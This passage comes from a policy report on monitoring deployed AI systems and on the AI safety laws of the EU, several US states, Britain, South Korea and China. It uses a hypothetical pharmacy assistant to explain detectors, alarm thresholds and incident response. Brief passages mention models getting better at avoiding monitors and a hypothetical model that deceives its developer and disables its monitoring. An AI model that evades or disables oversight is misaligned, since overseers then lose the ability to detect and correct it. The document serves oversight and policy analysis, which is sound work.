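A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations can easily get past pre-release tests. At the pharmacy assistant's volume, it would still produce about 100 dangerous conversations a month, which the chain has to find while the system is running. Monitoring also has to catch changes that nobody could have tested for in advance, such as a new drug that customers start asking about or a model update that alters how the assistant states doses.

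The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on AI monitoring in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) groups the workshop findings into six kinds of monitoring. At the pharmacy, these would cover whether the assistant still gives correct doses, whether its orders reach the branches, how people rely on it, whether anyone is attacking it, whether it complies with pharmacy law, and how it affects public health. Participants complained of a lack of standards, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

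### From the log to the off switch

Monitoring starts with the pharmacy's log, which should record, for each refill order, the customer's request, the assistant's reply, the patient record it used, the command it sent, what the branch did with the order, and which versions of the model and instructions were running. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends recording near misses and human corrections as well as accidents. A branch pharmacist's rejection of an order is a human correction, so the chain can collect this evidence with little extra work. Because the log may later matter in court, any edits to it should be detectable.

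Automated detectors then search the log. A simple one compares each order with the branch's live record, while a language model might look for dangerous advice. Pharmacists read the conversations that the detectors flag, along with a random sample of the rest. Customers and branch staff can report faults that nobody has written a detector for, but parents won't report a wrong dose if they don't know it is wrong.

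Somebody also has to decide how large a change sets off an alarm. Suppose branches normally reject about ten orders a day from customers who write in Spanish, and a model update doubles that to 20. Both numbers vary randomly from day to day. If the alarm goes off above 20 rejections a day, there will be less than one false alarm a year, but the chain will take a little over two days on average to notice the update. If it goes off above 15, the chain will probably notice on the first day, but there will be about 18 false alarms a year. The chain also has to count the Spanish orders separately, because ten extra rejections would go unnoticed in a national total of several hundred.

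An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it can act. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) gives hospitals a table that assigns each warning sign an owner, a limit and a response, up to withdrawing the system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, suggests reducing a suspect system's powers while people investigate. For example, the pharmacy's duty manager could stop the assistant from sending orders but let it keep answering questions about opening hours.

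Many organisations seem not to have settled who does what when an incident occurs. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), only about half of the published AI developer policies it covers describe a dedicated incident response process, though the other developers may have unpublished ones. In 2026, warnings inside OpenAI did not stop a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

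After an incident, the chain should protect patients first, then preserve the evidence, look for causes, correct the fault and test the correction before it turns ordering back on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends this sequence and warns against blaming only the component that made the last visible mistake. For example, the assistant may have sent a bad order because a branch was slow to enter a cancellation. The chain should record that cause in the hazard analysis so that the next team of testers will find it.

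### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose the chain runs a detector over every conversation. It catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. With 100 dangerous conversations among 10 million, a month's alarms are

true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one. Reading the alarms at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a month, or full-time work for 22 pharmacists. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $250,000 a month. The pharmacists would probably also stop paying attention. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts repeated.

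The chain could add a second stage between the detector and the pharmacists, in which a slower, more capable model reads each flagged conversation together with the patient's record. Suppose this costs 5 cents a conversation, and the model passes on 90% of the real alarms and only 2% of the false ones.

| Each month | Detector only | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations for pharmacists to read | about 100,100 | about 2,100 |
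| Dangerous conversations found | 95 | about 86 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 5 | about 14 |
| Cost of review | about $250,000 | about $10,000 |

Each month, the second stage saves $240,000 but misses nine or ten additional dangerous conversations. Under the Hand formula, the 22 pharmacists would be worth their cost only if promptly reviewing those conversations prevented an average of about $25,000 of harm per conversation. That is possible, since one fatal overdose would outweigh many harmless mistakes, so the chain could not assume that the cheaper arrangement was reasonable.

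The 2% figure is also optimistic. The conversations that the detector wrongly flagged are probably confusing ones, so a second model may misjudge them too, especially if it is a copy of the first. If it passed on 20% of the false alarms instead, the chain would need more than four full-time pharmacists to read them.

The chain also can't easily check that the detector catches 95% of dangerous conversations. The five it misses are among 9.9 million unflagged conversations, so a pharmacist who read 3,000 of those at random would almost certainly find none of the five. It would be better to add invented dangerous conversations to the stream and count how many the detector flags, although invented ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

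### What a law could measure

A law that requires monitoring could also require figures, starting with coverage, the share of the system's activity that monitoring captures. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that audits state what the company monitors, how often, and what change should lead to an investigation. Some activity will be hard to cover. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that employees may use AI services through personal accounts, as a branch pharmacist could easily do on a phone.

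Coverage limits everything that follows. If the monitoring sees 80% of conversations, the detectors catch 95% of the dangerous ones among them, and staff properly resolve 90% of the resulting alarms, the company deals with

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 68%

of the dangerous conversations. A developer that advertised only the 95% would be telling the truth and giving quite the wrong impression.

A law could also measure time to detect, which runs from the start of a fault to the first alarm, and time to respond, which runs from the alarm until customers are safe. Suppose a bad update causes 50 dangerous answers a day. If the chain takes three days to notice and another day to withdraw the update, 200 customers receive such an answer. If it notices in six hours and withdraws the update an hour later, about 15 do. Companies should report their slowest cases as well as their average, because an average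 can obscure one fault that ran for a month when fifty others lasted an hour. A company with no real incidents can still run drills and record how long they take, as *SoK* recommends. Meeting a statutory deadline for reporting an incident doesn't show that a company responded to it quickly.

The share of alarms resolved is the easiest figure to manipulate. Staff can close alarms unread, or managers can raise the threshold so there are fewer to close. A regulator could have an outsider reread a random sample of closed alarms and compare their conclusions with the original ones. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies under the EU's AI Act, including how they ensure that the logs show each part of the monitoring plan being carried out, and how the provider and the company using the system divide responsibility for the logs. That division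 would matter a great deal at the pharmacy, because three different companies may hold the branch's rejections, the assistant's conversations and the model's version history.

### When the developer is the user

Engineers at a model developer may let an AI agent write code and run experiments on the company's computers. The agent often has far more power than a pharmacy assistant, and no customers will complain if it misbehaves. Staff may also have switched off its safeguards to test it, as in AISI's hacking test of Mythos 5. A one-day response time might be tolerable for a slightly confusing answer about tablets, but an agent that can change the company's security settings could do serious damage within minutes.

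A developer can, however, monitor its own agents much more closely than the pharmacy chain can monitor its customers' conversations, because there are few enough false alarms for people to review. If engineers run 20,000 agent sessions a month and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewers have 200 false alarms to read. Even at an hour each, that is little more than one person's full-time work. Some models have become better at avoiding monitors, which is another reason to keep a human reviewer. The reviewer should not report to the manager whose project would stop.

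A legal definition of deployment could easily leave out internal use. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in at least partial operation. A coding agent that engineers use every day would arguably qualify, but a model still in training or testing might not, although it could be just as dangerous. A monitoring duty would need to cover internal use explicitly.

### What reports on medical devices reveal

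In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and the FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. None of them appears to use generative AI, so MAUDE is more useful for learning how reporting works than for learning how chatbots fail.

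Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most concerned a machine that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood glucose, but their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. No report gave the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Two reports were classed as deaths, but the device had apparently caused neither. A heart-rate monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

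Reports on individual patients cannot reveal some AI faults. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is plainly a malfunction, since someone with an 80% chance may well be healthy, so the error shows only across the whole group. Individual reports also miss the slow decline of a device whose patients have changed. Babic and colleagues suggest manufacturers report each quarter on significant changes in training data and conditions of use. In 2025 draft guidance quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA said manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale. Congress has since asked the agency whether it needs new powers to oversee this.

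According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of AI devices. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One surgical navigation system had eight unconfirmed reports in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Its current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but nobody can tell from the reports whether the system became more dangerous unless they also know how many operations used it before and after the change.

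Recalls are firmer evidence that something was wrong. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. Another study, summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Neither result shows how long the faults had gone unnoticed, because an update after authorisation may have introduced them.

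Directly reviewing a known number of cases can show more. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%). Of these, 67 reached the final medical notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the AI. Bad advice was common enough to measure, but injury from it was much harder to find, so the pharmacy chain would need to count both.

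### What crash reports reveal

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated cars since 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current rules, which also cover some driver-assistance systems. When an automated car crashes while driving itself, the company has five days to report it if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Many lesser crashes go into monthly reports. The five days start when the company hears an allegation, so it cannot wait to verify the crash first. NHTSA expects about 9,574 responses a year.

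Raw crash counts are a poor measure of how well automated cars drive. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The car was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the automated system engaged. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) discarded 25% of the records it studied, for reasons such as a person having been driving. It then set aside 78% of the remainder as less serious than the crashes people typically report to the police. That left about one record in six for a fair comparison with human drivers.

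Companies do not have to include mileage, so the reports alone cannot give a crash rate. NHTSA says the scheme is meant to give early warning rather than to rate safety performance, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the burden, or independent verification, because that would delay the reports. The agency does compare the reports with police reports, complaints and news coverage, which is sensible because the robotaxi company Cruise once filed an incomplete report.

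Crash data can serve as an early warning that leads to a repair. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes that prompted an investigation in May 2026. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles over software that could change lanes without yielding.

Crash data help much less with dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) recounts how a video from Atlanta led NHTSA to investigate Waymo's robotaxis for passing stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so there were no crash reports to reveal the problem. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles,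 stating that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was finished. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. For the pharmacy, the equivalent would be to keep counting early refills in Spanish after the developer has announced that the language fault is fixed.

Regulators can also act before a company has a fix ready. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's motor vehicle department barred the company's cars from state freeways after three had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions. Waymo then filed a recall over closed lanes while still working on the fix. No comparable authority monitors most chatbots, so a company's own staff usually have to decide whether to restrict one before a fix is ready.

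### Whose conversations are they?

The pharmacy's log would record people's illnesses, and some customers would stop asking about contraception or depression if they thought strangers were reading it. Removing names protects customers less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. A neighbour might recognise a customer if the log showed a rare drug, a small branch and a Tuesday afternoon.

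The chain can limit the loss of privacy by having software remove names before review, letting only pharmacists read full conversations, and recording who opened each one. When it reports a fault, it can often send the model developer an invented conversation that reproduces the problem instead of the customer's own words. But details that seem private may explain the fault, as with the assistant's answer about ibuprofen, which was dangerous because that customer took blood thinners.

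Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. If the chain deletes everything after two weeks, a customer who starts bleeding in the third week has lost the best evidence of what the assistant said. But keeping every conversation for years would create an attractive target for thieves. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the retention policy and keeping enough information to show when and how people used a system, with references to fuller logs where appropriate. The pharmacy might keep model versions and order records for years, ordinary conversations for a few months, and flagged ones until any dispute is over.

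Privacy law and contracts can also stop companies from sharing information with each other. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may block sharing too. A duty to monitor would therefore have to specify what a pharmacy may share with a model developer, or each company might cite privacy as a reason not to tell the others.

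### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy without contacting the developer, who receives no logs, cannot install an update and cannot switch the copy off. Users may also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Marking its output so that others can trace it is unreliable, because hostile users can easily remove such marks from text, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

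This need not weaken monitoring at the pharmacy. If the application developer ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer and the pharmacy chain could still log every conversation, and fewer companies would handle the medical details. The law could place the duty on whoever operates the system, while the model developer could publish a contact for fault reports and warn known users about serious faults. The application developer would then have to install the corrected version itself, and a regulator could check how long that took.

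Monitoring is difficult when a person downloads a model to do harm in private. No business, such as a pharmacy chain, stands between the developer and the user to monitor use, and the user has no reason to monitor themselves. A company that hosts models or rents out computers may notice something suspicious, but it may not see a model running on someone's own machine. For these uses, the developer has to do most of its work before publication, including testing copies with the safeguards removed, because it cannot recall the weights if monitoring elsewhere later reveals a danger.

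## Which laws already require these practices?

The European Union has written all three practices into law, although most of its duties for ordinary products have not taken effect yet. California, New York and Illinois mainly require the largest AI developers to publish their own safety process and follow it. Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care in 2024 but repealed it before any company had to comply.

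### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls certain medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also revise the analysis when monitoring reveals new risks. These steps amount to a hazard analysis, though the Act doesn't call it that and lets the provider choose its own method.

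Article 9 also requires testing before the system goes on sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds. The pharmacists who graded 3,000 conversations and found no failures could rule out a failure rate much above 1 in 1,000, but the provider would still have to decide whether 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, for example through poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. A provider could hardly demonstrate this without attacking its own system. But the article does not mention red-teaming, and a provider might try to comply by testing the system against a fixed list of old attacks.

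For monitoring, Article 72 requires a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. Companies that use the system must also monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

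The pharmacy assistant probably isn't a high-risk system if it gives only general facts about medicines. If its advice on individual doses makes it a medical device that needs outside certification, it probably is high-risk, though most of its incident reports would then be made under the existing rules for medical devices.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The duties will now apply to systems in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI in products that already need safety approval from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The delay spares companies from guessing what a regulator will accept, but until August 2028 a European patient could use a faulty AI device whose maker owes none of these duties under the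 AI Act.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the same Act has the most explicit red-teaming requirement of the Western laws compared here. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

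In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains the requirements in more detail. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer must always analyse four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Independent outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations,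 twice what METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Its reporting deadlines match those in Article 73 and add a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

A model that the developer never places on the market is mostly outside these duties. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and it exempts research and development before that point. A developer that plans a release still has to start early, because Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development and the code calls for lighter tests during training. A recital, an introductory passage that guides courts without binding them, also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

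A coding agent that writes the software customers use every day might be covered, because the company arguably needs the agent to provide its service. An agent that only runs research experiments probably would not be, even if it could change the company's security settings.

### California: a company's own rules become enforceable

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have revenue of more than $500 million a year.

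Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how it handles ten subjects. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside parties to assess risks, and identifying and responding to serious incidents. The list does not include red-teaming by name, and the statute does not require a particular method for any of the ten.

The developer then has to do what it described. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework, and a complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has already invoked this rule. Suppose one company promises that two outside teams will each spend three weeks attacking every new model, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both release a model after one afternoon of tests, the state can easily show that the first broke its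 promise, but the second can argue that an afternoon was appropriate. The penalty therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, much as negligence law does when plaintiffs can quote a company's policies against it. A ban on materially misleading statements weakens that incentive a little, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act. A developer's framework must address risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model's risks until it makes the model available to others.

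The statute also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, escaping control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If the pharmacy assistant gave 200 children the wrong dose, the harm would probably fall outside this definition.

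California's legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care an enforceable duty. The act preserves obligations under other laws, so an injured person can still sue for negligence.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is close to a duty of care because it would have required a judgement about the model, not only about the paperwork. The bill also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*.

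Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the original with a text modelled closely on California's law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It does not require an outside audit.

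New York's version has some advantages over California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, so a vague phrase like "appropriate testing" may be harder to defend. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the developers will pay the office's costs.

Illinois went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Parts of the act, including incident reporting, take effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have a framework like California's and hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first state law to mandate such audits.

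The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

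This addresses the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents, where nobody clearly held the power to restrict a model. An auditor could ask who holds that power and look for a time they used it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) argues that regulation is shifting more broadly from disclosure to verification. But the auditor checks compliance with the act and the company's framework, and neither sets a minimum amount of testing, so a company could pass by promising a few hours of tests and carrying them out.

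The fines in all three states are small for companies of this size. At the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The states' penalty clauses for safety violations cover only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but those clauses provide no fine if it didn't.

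### When the reporting clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. All three states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

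Suppose an engineer notices strange entries in a log on 1 March. By 4 March the security team has good reason to believe that a model deceived the company and disabled its monitoring, and on 10 March an investigation confirms it. New York and Illinois would require a report by 7 March, before the investigation ends. California's deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, but the statute doesn't define discovery. The report would be due on 19 March if a reasonable belief is enough, or 25 March if discovery requires confirmation. The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois gives officials a chance to respond while the danger continues, although the first reports will contain more mistakes. All three laws let developers correct their reports later.

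Many near misses would not trigger the reporting deadline. Under the states' shared definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or leads to a catastrophe. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer that stopped a dangerous agent before it did any harm could therefore conclude that it had nothing to report.

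### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The act covered a narrower set of harms than the frontier laws but a much broader range of systems, because it applied to models of any size.

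The duty did not cover other injuries, such as those from giving a child an adult dose. But the chain might have broken the act, which protected people with limited English, if the pharmacy assistant had wrongly refused refills to Spanish speakers more often than to English speakers.

The act addressed the vagueness of "reasonable care" with a presumption. A company using a high-risk system would be presumed careful if it had a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed the system every year and met several duties to inform consumers. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. The impact assessment was in effect a hazard analysis limited to discrimination, and it had to describe monitoring after launch. A company that used red-teaming to find and correct a violation could have a defence if it also followed a recognised risk framework. Companies had 90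 days to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered.

The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said it was mainly about discrimination in high-risk decisions. The best argument for such a duty is that a rejected applicant rarely knows what the software did and so has little basis for a lawsuit, whereas the company can test thousands of decisions together. Consumer Reports supported the bill but wanted stronger enforcement and less room for companies to hide evidence of discrimination as a trade secret. The attorney general's office also feared the safeguards were too weak.

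Technology companies objected to the law's cost and breadth. In a letter reported by The Colorado Sun (2024), the Colorado Technology Association argued that the definition of AI could describe all software. It also complained that consumers would appeal any decision they disliked because they could not tell which ones were discriminatory. Consumers do face that difficulty, which is also a reason to make companies check for discrimination themselves.

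Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" on 17 May 2024, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that could hold back innovation, and asked legislators to refine the act before its start date in February 2026.

Attempts to amend Colorado's AI Act failed in the 2025 session amid disagreement over how to change it, and a special session that August only delayed its start to 30 June 2026. Governor Polis then convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools.

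On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was "unconstitutionally vague", and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026), the department argued that the act forced companies to discriminate and would burden small businesses most. The department apparently reasoned that a company can avoid unequal results only by treating groups differently. The vagueness argument looks weaker, because courts apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases every day and the act listed steps that would normally satisfy it. No judge ruled on either argument. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while legislators worked on a replacement.

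They introduced it on 1 May, with less than two weeks of the session left. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, without much enthusiasm. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) quotes the senator blaming the industry's spending and describing the new bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". But the head of the state's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, thought it offered a way to hold companies accountable, and the chief executive of the shopping app Ibotta called it a marked improvement. A member of the working group warned that later changes could upset a compromise in which every side had given something up. Nobody testified against the bill at its first hearing, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

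Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general are gone. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell consumers when automated technology helps make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, consumers can ask for their data, correct it and request a human review. Developers must give their customers instructions and describe the system's limits. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 most companies will first get 60 days to correct a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the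 start.

Companies can still be liable if their systems discriminate, because the new act confirms that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions. Colorado has therefore replaced a duty to follow a process with a duty to avoid discriminatory results and give some notices, so companies no longer have to look for discrimination in their systems. The repeal doesn't show whether the original duty would have reduced discrimination at a reasonable cost, because no company ever had to meet it.

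### Federal pressure and the White House Accord

The Colorado lawsuit was part of a wider federal effort against state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on such laws, which Polis supported. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

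An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law overrides state law when Congress provides for it, or when a company could not obey both. In a proposed policy statement in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggested that even Colorado's weaker law might create such a conflict, by pushing developers to alter their models' outputs in ways that violate the federal ban on deceptive practices, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). This argument would be harder to make against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly concern risk assessments, published documents and incident reports.

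Supporters of a single federal law point to the cost of following many different state laws. This argument is fair for rules on automated decisions, which vary a good deal, but less persuasive for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers to start from the documents they already have for California or New York. All three states also provide for developers to meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.

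Federal safety measures have so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

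The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Even so, the accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. The accord sets no fine for a company that backs out, though one that falsely claimed in public to have kept its commitments might face a deception case.

### Britain and Asia

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but they still have no general legal duty to analyse hazards, red-team a model or report incidents. AISI tests models with the companies' agreement and cannot order a company to provide one. Existing regulators cover particular uses of AI, so a British version of the pharmacy assistant might need approval as a medical device, while the developer of the underlying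 model would have few legal duties beyond those in the general law of negligence.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, directly requires hazard analysis and monitoring. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, including some medical systems, need a risk management plan and human oversight. However, the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

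China is more specific about testing. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public-facing services that could influence opinion. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document that supports those rules, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A regulator can easily check this threshold, but a service could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. Much of the testing also concerns political content that the government wants to suppress, so a good score is weak evidence that a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

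### How the duties compare

The American frontier AI laws share most of their text, so the table mainly shows where they differ. "Own method" means the company must describe its approach and follow it.

| Law | Who is covered | Hazard analysis | Red-teaming | Monitoring and reporting | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers; some duties for users | Required | Testing required; red-teaming not named | Monitoring plan; reports in 2, 10 or 15 days | Certification for some products | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
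| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Required | Required | Incident tracking; reports in 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
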